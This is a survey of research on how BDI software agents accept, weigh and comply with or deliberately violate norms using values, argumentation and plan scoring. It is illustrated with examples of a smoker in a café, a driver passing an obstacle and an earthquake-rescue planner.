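Criado, Argente and Botti, in *Normative Deliberation in Graded BDI Agents*, give a simple example of a bridge rule. If an agent desires an outcome to one degree and believes to another degree that an action will bring it about, it desires that action to a degree computed from both. In the paper, an irrigator believes to degree 0.5 that irrigating his field halfway will give a high-quality crop. If he desired such a crop to degree 0.8 and the rule multiplied the two numbers, his desire to irrigate halfway would have degree 0.4.

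A norm passes through the contexts in four steps:

1. The agent infers from messages and from other agents' behaviour that a norm is in force, and stores it in the norm acquisition context.
2. When the norm's condition holds, a bridge rule puts a concrete instance of it, such as "don't smoke here now", into the norm compliance context.
3. The agent decides which of these instances to obey.
4. Further bridge rules turn the chosen instances into desires, which influence the choice of plan.

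In the third step, Criado and colleagues use a theory of coherence. The agent builds a network in which positive links join statements that support each other and negative links join statements that conflict. It then accepts some statements and rejects the rest so that the links it satisfies have the greatest total weight. A negative link would join the law and the friends' norm, and the agent would satisfy it by accepting one and rejecting the other.

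For consistency, the fourth step requires that the degrees to which an agent wants and rejects the same thing add up to at most 1. A smoker who wants to smoke to degree 0.7 can therefore reject smoking to degree 0.3 at most. If the ban would make him reject it to degree 0.5, one of the two numbers has to change.

The value context of Szabo, Such and Criado contains *promote* statements and matching *demote* statements. For example, *promote(v, γ, d)* means that outcome γ promotes value *v* to degree *d*. The values come from Schwartz's list of ten. A designer can add a constraint that stops an outcome from both promoting and demoting the same value.

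A bridge rule can then use values as well as norms to set the degree of a desire, and the choice of function matters a great deal. Suppose the ban on its own would give the smoker a desire of 0.4 not to smoke. The next table combines this with the value scores of the health-minded and the sociable smoker in two ways, both chosen for illustration:

| How the rule combines norm and values | Health-minded (score 0.35) | Sociable (score −0.13) |
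|---|---|---|
| Average of the two numbers | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Product, with negative scores set to 0 | 0.14 | 0 |

With the average, the sociable smoker still gets a weak desire to obey a law that his values oppose, so his values are just one more influence on him. The product gives him no such desire, which makes his values a true filter. But the product also weakens the desire when values and norm agree, so the health-minded smoker has less reason to obey the ban than if he had no values. A designer could avoid this by using the value score only to decide whether the norm passes, and leaving the desire at 0.4 if it does.

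### Choosing norms for a whole society

A regulator can use a similar score to decide which norms to introduce. In the method of Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, the regulator starts with a list of proposed norms and picks the best set. Their example is border control at an airport:

| Norm | Content |
|---|---|
| n1 | all passengers may cross the border without any further action |
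| n2 | all passengers must register their passport |
| n3 | all passengers must fill in a form |
| n4 | local passengers must fill in a form |
| n5 | visitors must fill in a form |

The regulator records how the norms are related. Norm n1 is incompatible with n2 and n3. Norms n2 and n3 can substitute for each other, and n3 generalizes n4 and n5. A set of norms is "sound" if it contains no incompatible or redundant norms.

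The regulator also ranks the society's values and rates each norm's support for each value from −1 to 1. The program turns the ranking into numbers and adds them up:

```
utility(v)   = random number between 0 and 1
               + utilities of the values ranked immediately below v
support(n)   = sum over all values v of  utility(v) × rate(v, n)
support(set) = sum of support(n) over the norms in the set
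```

The second line is the café formula with utilities as weights. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017), an earlier version of the method, required the regulator to rank all values in a single order. Serramia and colleagues let the regulator leave some values unranked. The random numbers make ties unlikely, but they also make it random which of two unranked values counts for more.

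Finally, a standard optimisation program looks for the sound set that does best on three criteria: support for values, low cost within a budget, and how many of the proposed norms the set represents. The regulator decides how much each criterion matters. A norm that the society's values oppose can therefore still be selected if it is cheap and general, whereas a filter would reject it.

#### A problem with the border example

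Suppose the society prefers free movement to safety, and norms are chosen only by the values they promote and demote. Norm n1 fully promotes free movement and fully demotes safety, and the other four norms do the reverse. Serramia and colleagues report two equally good solutions, n1 with n4 and n1 with n5.

The published solutions don't follow from the paper's formulas. If the utility of free movement exceeds that of safety by *a*, then n1 has a support of *a* and each of the other norms has −*a*. Norm n1 alone scores *a*, but n1 with n4 scores 0. The solutions are correct only if the program counts promotions and ignores demotions.

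The program also divides the support by the total for all proposed norms, to put it on the same scale as the other two criteria. Here that total is *a* − 4*a* = −3*a*. Dividing by a negative number reverses the ranking, so the program would favour the norms that the society's values oppose. Both problems look easy to repair, for example by dividing by the sum of the absolute values. They don't affect the timing experiments with values, which set every rate to 1, but those experiments therefore never included a norm that demotes anything.

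The solution is also odd in that it lets everyone cross without any further action but makes locals fill in a form. The program allows this because the regulator did not list n1 and n4 as incompatible, so the quality of the result depends on the regulator's list.

#### Speed, and the work that remains

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The program still performed well in practice. With 5,000 norms, the median time was 199 seconds without values and 227 seconds when Serramia and colleagues linked norms to values at random. With 1,000 norms, it took about 7 seconds either way. Values that clearly favoured some norms over others made the problem easier, because the program could discard the weak candidates.

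Serramia and colleagues suggest using the method for *Parlement et Citoyens*, a website where French citizens take part in lawmaking. By November 2017 it had collected 1,411 proposals, which the program could probably handle in well under five minutes. But these form almost a million pairs, and someone would have to check which pairs conflict or overlap. Serramia and colleagues leave detecting such relations automatically to future work.

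#### Why a society's choice differs from an agent's

A regulator can avoid conflicts by never enacting incompatible norms, but the smoker doesn't have that option. The law, the custom and his own resolution come from different sources, and nobody checked them against each other. He can decide not to comply with the ban, but he can't repeal it and may still have to pay the fine.

The effects also depend on who is scoring the ban. A regulator counts what happens when most people comply, which is clean air for the staff, while the smoker counts only what his own compliance adds. If he cares mainly about the staff's health and his friends smoke anyway, it adds little. Suppose this lowers the law's effect on health from 0.6 to 0.1. The law's score for the torn smoker then falls from 0.13 to −0.02, and the law no longer passes. With the same weights, a ban can therefore pass as public policy but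 fail as a personal goal.

A regulator also needs a single ranking of values for everyone. Serramia and colleagues suggest using values that the society shares, or those in the programme of an elected government. Some of the chosen norms will fail the filters of members with other priorities. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, describe a system as in equilibrium when its norms and its members' values align. They don't expect this to last, since members come and go, and both values and norms change. They propose restoring equilibrium by refining the norms and influencing the members' values. Influencing values is the more troubling method, because a regulator could use it to make any norm look well aligned.

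### When a reason counts twice

Scores can mislead when obedience is one of the values. If lawfulness is removed from the torn smoker's values, his score for the law falls from 0.13 to −0.07, and his score for the friends' norm rises from 0.06 to 0.26. So he decides not to smoke at the table only because lawfulness is among his values.

Whether this is a mistake depends on why he values lawfulness. If he respects laws because they tend to protect people's health, the ban's health benefit is counted twice, once under health and again under lawfulness. If he thinks people who live together should follow common rules, whatever those rules protect, lawfulness is a separate reason and belongs in the sum. The designer can test this by asking whether he would obey a pointless law, such as a rule about the size of the no-smoking sign. If he wouldn't, lawfulness probably adds nothing to his other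 values and the designer should leave it out.

Another response is to let the law replace the reasons behind it. A footballer who accepts the referee's offside call goes by that call instead of adding it to his own opinion of where the striker stood. An agent that accepts the legislature's judgement about smoke could likewise leave health out when it scores the ban. For the torn smoker, this gives 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, so the ban fails. Lawfulness would need a larger weight to make up for the reasons the law replaced. This seems right for someone who trusts the legislature, but a foolish law would again get as much support as a sensible one.

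An agent can also double count when it adds up the scores of several norms. The law and the resolution both require the torn smoker not to smoke at the table, so adding their scores, 0.13 and 0.02, counts twice the health benefit of not smoking one cigarette. The method of Serramia and colleagues partly prevents this, since it never selects two norms that the regulator has marked as interchangeable. An individual agent can avoid the problem by scoring each action once, with all its effects.

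How the designer divides up the values can also change whether a norm passes. If health, belonging and lawfulness have equal weights, the friends' norm scores −0.27 and fails. If the designer splits belonging into friendship and loyalty and gives all four values a weight of 0.25, the norm scores 0.25 × (−0.8 + 1 + 1 − 1) = 0.05 and passes, although nothing about the smoker has changed. A designer who splits a value should therefore divide its weight between the new values.

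### Small changes of weight

The torn smoker's scores are close to 0, so small changes in his weights can change what he does. In this table, lawfulness stays at 0.2 while a little weight moves between health and belonging:

| Health | Belonging | Law | Friends | Resolution | At the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.08 | doesn't smoke, no conflict |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.02 | doesn't smoke, the law ranks first |
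| 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.02 | smokes, the friends' norm ranks first |

Nobody can measure how much a person cares about health to within 0.03, either by asking them or by inferring it from their behaviour. The resolution's effects on values can't be measured any more precisely, yet it would fail if it harmed belonging by 0.55 instead of 0.5.

This sensitivity isn't always a defect. Someone torn between his friends and his health may well decide differently on two similar evenings, and a model of him should be sensitive near the point where he is undecided. The other two smokers' scores are much further from 0, so shifts of this size don't change which norms they accept. The designer should run the model with slightly different weights to check whether a given result still holds.

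A threshold above 0 can stop an agent from adopting norms that it barely supports. With a threshold of 0.05, the torn smoker drops his resolution, which scores 0.02, and keeps the other two norms. But one of those, his friends' norm, scores only 0.06, so he still adopts a norm that he barely supports.

Two thresholds work better for an agent that keeps reconsidering its norms. It could adopt a norm when the score rises above 0.05 and drop it only when the score falls below −0.05, so that small fluctuations don't make it switch back and forth. However, two agents with identical weights can then follow different norms because one of them started with a higher score. This is plausible for people, who often stick with a rule after the reasons for it have weakened.

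A threshold can also apply to a single value. Suppose the agent rejects any norm with an effect on health below −0.7, whatever its total score. The friends' norm, with an effect on health of −0.8, then fails even for the sociable smoker, for whom its total was 0.44. Such a limit suits values that an agent should not readily trade for others. However, it adds a new cutoff, and a slight difference in an estimated effect near −0.7 can determine whether the agent rejects a norm.

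### Values without a common unit

The formula assumes that the agent can exchange any value for any other at a fixed rate. For the health-minded smoker, a loss of 0.3 in health cancels a gain of 0.5 in belonging. Many people would deny having such a rate. Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common unit measures both.

A well-known argument for incommensurability uses small improvements. Suppose the smoker can't say whether an evening of smoking with his friends is better or worse than keeping his resolution. If the two were equally good, adding a free coffee to one should make that one better. But most people in this position still couldn't say which was better. So neither option is better, and they aren't equal. Two scores can't represent this, because one number is always greater than, less than or equal to another.

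A defender of scoring could reply that the smoker does have an exchange rate but knows it only roughly. A coffee doesn't decide his choice because its value is small compared with his uncertainty. He would behave the same way if he had no exchange rate, so an observer would struggle to tell the two cases apart. A designer doesn't need to decide who is right, because the agent can work with a range of weights in either case.

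If the agent knows only that health matters at least as much as belonging, and belonging at least as much as lawfulness, many sets of weights are possible. Because the score is a weighted sum, the highest and lowest possible scores each occur at one of three extremes: all the weight on health, equal weights for health and belonging, or equal weights for all three values.

| Norm | Health only | Health and belonging | All three equal | Result |
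|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.37 | passes |
| Friends | −0.80 | 0.10 | −0.27 | undecided |
| Resolution | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.13 | passes |

The law and the resolution pass under every set of weights that fits the order, so the agent can adopt them without knowing its exact weights. Whether the friends' norm passes depends on those weights. But if belonging ranks first, health second and lawfulness third, the order does not decide any of the three norms. The sociable smoker and the torn smoker share this order but accept different norms. A program can check when an order is enough without weights.

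Purely qualitative methods use only the order of the values. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar present both quantitative and qualitative ways of selecting norms for a society. A simple qualitative rule would be to compare two norms by their effect on the most important value, and consider the next value only if they tie. The agent wouldn't need weights or random numbers. However, the smallest advantage on the most important value would outweigh any loss on the others, which is a stronger assumption than a fixed exchange rate. The rule also needs a complete order, so it doesn't help with values that the agent can't rank.

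Szabo, Such and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Quantitative and Qualitative Reasoning for Value Alignment*, try to combine the two approaches with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small numbers as well as ordinary ones and follow the usual rules of arithmetic. If the smoker gives health an infinitely large weight, ω, and gives belonging and lawfulness ordinary weights, the friends' norm scores −0.8ω plus some ordinary number, which is negative however much he cares about his friends. Belonging and lawfulness can still be weighed against each other, and they decide the result when a norm has no effect on health.

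Infinite weights are useful for an agent with a few values it must never sacrifice for convenience, but they work badly for most everyday values. An agent with an infinite weight on health would have to refuse a norm of lighting candles at a birthday party, because even a trace of smoke would outweigh everyone's enjoyment.

Szabo and colleagues also allow weights of zero, for values the agent is indifferent to, and negative weights, for values it is hostile to. If the torn smoker's weight for lawfulness changes from 0.2 to −0.2, the law's score drops from 0.13 to −0.27 and the friends' norm's score rises from 0.06 to 0.46. Such an agent could help model the Dutch backlash against smoking laws.

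None of these methods specifies what the agent should do about a norm that remains undecided. The agent could fall back on a default, such as obeying the law when in doubt, or ask its user. It could also set out the arguments for and against complying, each based on a value, and determine which ones are not defeated by the others.

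## Arguing from values about when to obey a norm

A smoker who knows the order of his values but not their weights may be unable to score his friends' norm, but he can still list reasons for and against smoking with them and see which reasons survive the objections. An agent can do the same by building arguments for and against each action from the values that the action affects. Its value ordering determines which objections succeed. The approach grew out of the study of legal argument, where two judges can agree on every fact of a case and still reach different verdicts because they rank the purposes of the law differently.

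### Turning a value into an argument

Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, build every argument on one pattern. Here it is with the smoker's reason for joining in:

| Part of the argument | In the café |
|---|---|
| Current circumstances | his friends are smoking at the table and expect him to join in |
| Action | smoke at the table |
| New circumstances | he is smoking with them, and the air is worse |
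| Goal | his friends go on treating him as one of the group |
| Value promoted | loyalty |

Lighting a cigarette changes many things. The goal is the part of the change that the smoker cares about, and the value explains why he cares. In a negative version of the pattern, the reason for an action is that it avoids a state, such as the staff having to breathe more smoke, that would demote a value.

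Any such argument is provisional. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list 17 critical questions for challenging one. These matter most for norms:

| Critical question | A possible challenge in the café |
|---|---|
| Are the circumstances as stated? | His friends may not expect him to smoke at all. |
| Will the action achieve the goal? | They may tease him anyway for giving up on his resolution. |
| Is there another way to promote the same value? | He could buy the next round. |
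| Does the action have a side effect that demotes some value? | The staff breathe his smoke. |
| Does it rule out an action that would promote another value? | He can't smoke and keep his resolution. |
| Is the value legitimate? | Annoying the landlord isn't a respectable value. |
| Will the other agents do their part? | Smoking outside together works only if his friends come along. |

Each challenge becomes a new argument that attacks the old one, and the agent can question the new argument in the same way.

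### Attacks that succeed for one audience and fail for another

Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* starts from disagreements in which neither side can prove the other wrong. His framework has a set of arguments, a record of which arguments attack which others, and a value for each argument. An "audience" is an ordering of those values. The term comes from the idea that a speaker has to persuade particular listeners, but an agent deciding for itself is its own audience.

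An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the value of the attacked argument above the value of the attacker. A successful attack is called a defeat. The agent then looks for a set of arguments that meets three conditions:

- No argument in the set defeats another one in it.
- If an outside argument defeats a member of the set, some member defeats that outside argument in turn.
- The agent can't add any further argument without breaking one of the first two conditions.

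Three arguments are enough to show how this works. Suppose the smoker's friends refuse to leave the table:

| | Argument | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Smoke at the table, to remain one of the group. | loyalty |
| B | Don't smoke at the table, so that the staff don't have to breathe the smoke. | health |
| C | Smoke at the table, to satisfy the craving. | pleasure |

B attacks A and C, and each of them attacks B. Two smokers with different orderings reach opposite decisions:

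| Ordering | Defeats | Accepted arguments | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| health, loyalty, pleasure | B defeats A and C | B | doesn't smoke |
| loyalty, health, pleasure | A defeats B, and B defeats C | A and C | smokes |

The second smoker accepts C even though he ranks health above pleasure. Without A, B would defeat C, but A defeats B, so C is left undefeated.

The law does not appear in either smoker's arguments. The ban affects the decision only through the health it protects, unless the smoker also values lawfulness, which would give him a fourth argument. The friends' norm and his own resolution affect the decision in the same way, through loyalty and health respectively. One framework can therefore handle legal, social and personal norms without ranking their sources.

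An agent can choose what to care about but not what is true, so Atkinson and Bench-Capon give factual statements the value "truth", which every audience ranks first. If the friends have hired the café for the night and the staff have gone home, this fact defeats B for both smokers. The health-minded one will then light up too unless he has another argument against smoking, perhaps one about his own lungs.

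Because the values are strictly ordered and have no weights, loyalty and pleasure together never outweigh health if health ranks first. The ordering also can't settle a conflict within one value. Suppose the smoker has an argument for joining in, based on loyalty to his friends, and an argument against it, based on loyalty to his wife, because he promised her he would quit. The two arguments defeat each other, which leaves him with two acceptable sets of arguments and no way to choose between them.

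### Hal, Carla and the insulin

Atkinson and Bench-Capon test the method on a problem from legal philosophy. Hal and Carla are both diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die unless he breaks into Carla's house and takes hers, which she will need later. Jules Coleman argued that Hal may take the insulin but should compensate her. George Christie replied that Hal would be justified in taking it even if he had no money, because nobody should die of poverty. Christie concluded that Hal can't be obliged to pay even if he has money.

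The model uses two values for each person, life and freedom. Losing one's money demotes freedom. Everyone ranks life above freedom, but people differ in whose life and freedom they put first. The answer depends on who can afford to replace the insulin:

| Who has money | Should Hal take the insulin? | Should he compensate Carla? |
|---|---|---|
| neither | only if he ranks his own life above hers | he can't |
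| only Carla | yes, his life outranks her freedom | he can't |
| only Hal | yes | yes, her life outranks his freedom |
| both | yes | undecided, his freedom against hers |

This seems a sensible middle position between Coleman's and Christie's. The first row is less convincing. If both lives count equally, Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude that Hal should leave the insulin and die. But this follows from how they set up the attacks. The argument against taking the insulin attacks the argument for taking it, but not the reverse, so the argument against prevails when the lives count equally. If each argument attacked the other, neither choice would be better, which would fit their own remark that a lawmaker would be indifferent between the two outcomes.

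Hal also has to decide without knowing whether Carla has money. Atkinson and Bench-Capon require him to find an action that his ordering of values supports in every situation he might be in. If he has money, he should take the insulin and pay, because her life may depend on the payment. If he has none, no choice is certain to be right, and they call taking the insulin "excusable".

They also distinguish self-interest from selfishness. A self-interested Hal ranks his life above Carla's and his freedom above hers, but still ranks her life above his freedom, so he pays whenever she might otherwise die. A selfish Hal ranks his freedom above her life and keeps the money. An action that only the selfish ordering supports may be prudent, but they don't count it as morally permissible.

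A law that permits Hal to take the insulin and obliges him to pay if he can leads to an acceptable outcome in all four situations. It favours Carla when both have money, so it isn't quite neutral. A strictly neutral law would let Hal decide whether to pay, which works only if people like him aren't selfish. Atkinson and Bench-Capon regard the choice between these laws as a political one about how far to trust citizens.

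Atkinson and Bench-Capon report a simulation in which the state can give Carla insulin and fine Hal. If Carla expects free insulin, she never buys any, even when she can afford it. Because her life is no longer in danger, Hal also stops compensating her unless he puts her interests before his own. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest adding a value for the stigma of being fined. If Hal cares enough about the stigma, he compensates Carla even if he is otherwise selfish. A legal norm can therefore weaken the moral reasons for doing what it requires, and some respect for the law has to replace them.

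### Why fixed rules fail in unforeseen cases

In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) apply this kind of argument to deciding when an agent should break a norm. They object to both of the usual ways of making agents follow norms.

One way to enforce a norm is regimentation, which makes violating it impossible. If a town puts up bollards to keep vehicles out of a park, an engineer can prove that no vehicle will get in, but only for the situations in the engineer's model. If someone in the park has a heart attack, the bollards also keep the ambulance out, even though the norm was meant to protect people in the park.

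The other way is to give the agent explicit rules. An ambulance driver could break the rule against vehicles, but would face a conflict between that rule and the duty to provide medical help. The designer can write an exception for ambulances, but there will always be another case nobody thought of. Penalties can make this worse, because they discourage justified violations as well as unjustified ones. In *When and How to Violate Norms*, a shorter paper, Bench-Capon and Modgil consider waiving the penalty when a violation was justified. The agent and the authority would have to agree that the violation was justified, and they often don't, as the examples of Gandhi and Mandela show.

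Bench-Capon and Modgil instead propose an agent that can work out what to do without relying on the norms, but doesn't have to do so every time. They follow the philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that sensible people think hard about difficult cases and turn the result into a principle for similar cases later. The agent would likewise usually follow its norms and argue from values only when something unusual happens. Each justified violation could then become an exception to the norm. The papers leave open how the agent would notice that a case is so unusual that it should argue from values.

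### Choosing whether and how to break a traffic rule

Bench-Capon and Modgil use the example of the rule that British drivers keep to the left, which serves progress and safety. A driver finds a stationary obstacle in his lane while another car approaches in the other lane. Both cars can still stop safely.

The agent works in three stages. It builds a model of the possible actions and their effects on each value, decides what it believes about the current state and the other driver, and then evaluates the arguments. Each driver has five options: continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement. This gives 25 combinations, which fall into a few groups:

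| The driver | The oncoming car | Effect on values |
|---|---|---|
| continues or slows down | does anything | he hits the obstacle, which demotes his progress and safety |
| stops | does anything | his progress is demoted, but not his safety |
| changes lane | continues or slows down | a head-on collision demotes both drivers' progress and safety |
| changes lane | stops | only the other driver's progress is demoted |
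| changes lane | changes lane | the other driver's progress and safety are demoted |
| changes lane | mounts the pavement | pedestrians may be hurt |
| mounts the pavement | does anything | pedestrians may be hurt |

The first two rows obey the rule and the rest break it. Every way of obeying it demotes at least one of the values the rule is meant to promote, so the agent has a reason to consider breaking it. Changing lane does the least damage if the other car stops, but the most obvious damage if it doesn't. A driver who cares more about safety than progress will therefore stop and wait, as Bench-Capon and Modgil expect most people to do.

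If the other lane is empty, changing lane demotes none of these values. It is better than waiting, and better than mounting the pavement even if pedestrians are very unlikely to be there. The agent can therefore use the same model to decide whether to break the rule and how best to break it.

What happens depends on the other car as well as the driver's choice. This is the last critical question in the café table, and Bench-Capon and Modgil offer two ways to deal with it. The agent can argue about the other driver, for example that he is unlikely to be reckless and will stop. Or it can estimate how probable each response is and calculate an expected value, which requires numbers again. The first option is risky if both drivers use it, because the oncoming driver may carry on at full speed, assuming that nobody would be reckless enough to pull out in front of him.

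The lane-changing example makes the method look more powerful than it is. When the road is clear, changing lane harms nothing, so every ordering of progress and safety gives the same answer. The ordering matters only when a car is coming, and then most drivers obey the rule. Few people would call it a violation to pass a parked van on an empty road, but Bench-Capon and Modgil say in the shorter paper that they count any departure from the main rule as a violation, even if the law already has an exception for it. The ambulance in the park is a better test because somebody has to decide that a life matters more than a rule.

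### Arguing about what a value means

So far, the agent knows which values each action promotes or demotes. Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues (2009) let the agent argue about this too, because they see values as abstract and open to many interpretations. They define values as preferences and add argument patterns for working out whether something promotes or demotes a value. The agent can then use its value system to resolve conflicts between the values it pursues.

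*Arguing About Preferences And Decisions* describes a chain of justification in which values justify goals and goals justify decisions. Two agents can hold the same value and still disagree about what it consists of, as when two people care equally about the environment but disagree about electric cars. If one of a smoker's friends thinks loyalty means smoking with him and another thinks it means helping him quit, their arguments will support opposite actions.

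This improves on a fixed table of which norms serve which values, because an agent asked why a ban on smoking at the table is good for health can give an argument that others can attack. But the agent also has more to argue about, and a stubborn agent has more ways to reach the conclusion it wants. Defining values as preferences brings back the objection that values are only a preference order under another name.

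### Arguing about whole plans

A norm can also conflict with a plan that takes several steps. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, consider an agent that helps rescuers after an earthquake. It has two goals and two norms, each with a number attached:

| | Content | Worth or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | run a hospital, which needs medics, medicines and water | worth 25 |
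| Goal | organise a camp for survivors, which needs a secure area and a shelter | worth 18 |
| Norm | don't build a shelter within 3 time units of detecting shocks | breaking it costs 5 |
| Norm | stop distributing water for 2 time units once poison is detected in it | breaking it costs 10 |

Shams and colleagues describe an agent that generates plans that achieve at least one goal, including plans that break norms. For each plan, the agent adds up the value of the goals achieved and subtracts the penalties for the norms broken, then picks a plan with the highest total. Unlike the arguments about a single cigarette or lane change, this method allows for actions that take time and overlap. Shams and colleagues also prove that their program finds all and only the correct solutions.

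Scoring plans this way can lead to strange results, though. Suppose the agent finds poison and can supply the hospital in time only by leaving the water on. A plan that achieves both goals this way scores 25 + 18 − 10 = 33. A plan that stops the water and sets up only the camp scores 18. The agent would pick the first plan and give poisoned water to the patients. The score subtracts 10 for breaking the norm but doesn't reflect that the norm protects the same people the hospital is meant to help. An agent arguing from values could object that the poisoned water demotes health, which is the reason for having a hospital.

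The same group uses arguments to explain why a plan is justified. *Normative Practical Reasoning via Argumentation and Dialogue* turns the goals that the best plan achieves and the norms it complies with into arguments, so that the agent can explain its actions to people. *Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals, and Norms* (2019) adds conflicts among goals, among norms and between the two, and represents them as attacks. The agent can then tell a rescuer that it gave up the camp to comply with the shelter norm. To explain why that norm should take priority, the agent would also need the values behind it.

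### What the agent can explain, and what it needs to know

The main advantage of arguing from values is that people can inspect the reasons for a decision. The loyal smoker smoked because his friends expected it, and the objection about the staff failed because he ranks loyalty above health. Someone who disagrees can dispute the facts, the predicted effects, the link to loyalty or the ranking itself. A total score of 0.06 for the friends' norm doesn't show which of these to question until someone breaks the sum into its terms.

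Bench-Capon and Modgil think the BDI model lacks this. A BDI agent can tell why a desire is active now, but it has no reason for having that desire at all, which a value would supply. They expect a complete agent to combine the BDI model with value-based argument. The norm filter is the natural place for the arguments. The agent would let a norm through if an argument for complying with it survives, instead of comparing the best and worst effects of complying.

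To argue this way, an agent needs a model of what every action does. With five options each, two drivers have 25 combinations of actions, three have 125 and four have 625. Bench-Capon and Modgil reject fixed rules because nobody can foresee every situation, but the model has the same problem, since an agent can't argue about an ambulance unless its model includes heart attacks and what a delay does to the patient. Building the model on the spot helps only if the agent already has the relevant general knowledge. They leave for future work how to apply a value ordering to genuinely new situations.

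Another risk is that the agent will argue its way out of any norm whose purpose it ranks low. The loyal smoker ignores the ban whenever his friends smoke, no matter how much smoke the staff breathe. An agent can also get the result it wants by describing the case differently. Bench-Capon and Modgil discuss the fable in which an ant works all summer while a grasshopper sings, and the ant refuses to feed her in winter, so she starves. Refusing is hard to defend if it only lets the ant enjoy more food, since he is then putting his pleasure above her life. The same refusal looks more respectable when described as promoting justice, because she chose not to work.

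Atkinson and Bench-Capon's partial answer is that a moral agent may not rank a lesser value of its own above a more important value of someone else. This rule excludes the selfish Hal, because everyone in that example agrees that life matters more than freedom. The rule doesn't help in the café, where people disagree about whether loyalty to friends matters more than the health of the staff.

Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that designers must give agents a value ordering that the agents' society accepts, taken from sources such as court decisions and traditional stories. Several orderings may be acceptable, so some agents would still break norms that others keep. An agent with such an ordering is unlikely to decide to break a law that most people consider important. But it is also unlikely to side with a dissident like Mandela if its ordering comes from the decisions of the courts that convicted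 him.

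## From an accepted norm to a plan or a deliberate violation

An agent that accepts a norm still has to act on it. A commuter may agree that passengers should pay for the train, but he has to buy the ticket somewhere, and some mornings he may ride without one or take the car instead. He could argue from his values to decide whether such a violation is justified. But a BDI agent acts by choosing among stored plans, so its designer has to connect the norm to those plans.

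### Choosing plans by their effects on values

*No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for BDI agents to use their values to choose plans. Its example is a robot that gets a meal for an elderly user. The robot can order pizza from a local shop or from a cheaper multinational chain (the "evil" pizza), heat up a frozen meal, or make toast. The designer labels the plans with numbers for their effects on four values: satisfying the user's desires, his health, his wealth, and sustainability.

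For each value, the robot stores a target and a current level, which falls over time much as the tanks of Heidari and colleagues leak. It picks the meal that minimises the remaining shortfall:

```
shortfall = sum over all values v of
            salience(v) × (max(target(v) − level(v), 0))²
```

Here *level* is the level after the meal, and *salience* is how much the value matters for the goal at hand. Squaring makes one large gap count for more than several small ones, and a value that is already above its target adds nothing. Suppose all targets are 100, all saliences are 1, and the levels before the meal are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. The effects in the paper then give these totals:

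| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Evil pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |

Cranefield and colleagues report local pizza as the best choice in this situation, but by their own formula and numbers the frozen meal is best by a wide margin. Two of their other results do fit the numbers, namely that the frozen meal is best when all four values are equally important and that toast is best when wealth overrides everything else.

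The robot evaluates a whole course of action at once, because an early choice can affect a later one. If it chooses the local shop, the user can walk there in good weather, which adds 4 to his health. The robot doesn't know the weather yet, so it averages over a 50% chance of rain. A standard solver found the best course of action in 0.23 seconds, which is fast enough for choosing dinner. Cranefield and colleagues leave larger problems to future work.

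The same values also apply to unrelated decisions. Someone who is trying to lose weight may still eat cake on his birthday, but his concern for health can make him walk to the shop for it instead of driving.

But the robot's plans contain no norms. An agent with a norm filter also needs a way to get from accepted norms to plans.

### Valuings

Few designers could say why walking to the pizza shop should add 4 to someone's health rather than 3 or 6. Later work replaces such numbers with valuings, a term from the psychologist Bertram Malle. A valuing directly expresses "the positive or negative affect toward the action or its outcome", as when someone appreciates snow. Malle treats valuings as a separate kind of reason for acting, alongside beliefs and desires. In a program, valuings are short labels on a plan, such as "slow", "sustainable" or "costs nothing". The agent prefers some labels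 to others, and these preferences can depend on its values. For example, an agent that values social good may prefer "sustainable" to "fast".

*Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022) uses valuings to explain an agent's choices. Jo, a visiting academic, can get a free "coffee-like substance" from the kitchen, good coffee from a machine in Ann's office, or very good but expensive coffee from a shop. He cares most about quality, then money, then distance. If he goes to the shop, the program can explain that he had money, that Ann was out, and that he preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's.

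In a first survey, 109 people ranked five explanations of such a choice. The two most popular both contained valuings, one of them a concrete comparison of the form "better than the kitchen and cheaper than the shop". In a second survey, with a different scenario, valuings were again most strongly associated with which explanations people preferred. These surveys show that people like to hear valuings as reasons, but not whether valuings help people or agents choose well.

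### Turning a norm into a goal with three plans

*Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (2026) applies valuings to norms. Winikoff and colleagues want an agent that can add a step to its plan to comply with a norm, knowingly break a norm, or switch to a different plan because of one. They also want this to work in existing, unmodified BDI programming languages. Several of the earlier designs they review let an agent violate norms or consider them when it selects plans, but none also lets it add steps.

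They begin by turning each norm into a goal with three plans. Which actions the plans contain depends on whether the norm says "must" or "must not":

| Plan | When the agent can use it | "Must buy a ticket" | "Must not make phone calls" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violate | the norm addresses the agent | do nothing | make the call |
| Comply | the norm addresses the agent | buy a ticket | do nothing |
| Not applicable | the norm doesn't address the agent | do nothing | make the call |

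The goal here is roughly to "deal with the ticket norm" rather than to comply with it, because the agent also achieves the goal by carrying out the "violate" plan. The agent therefore can't overlook a norm it has linked to its plans, but can still break it.

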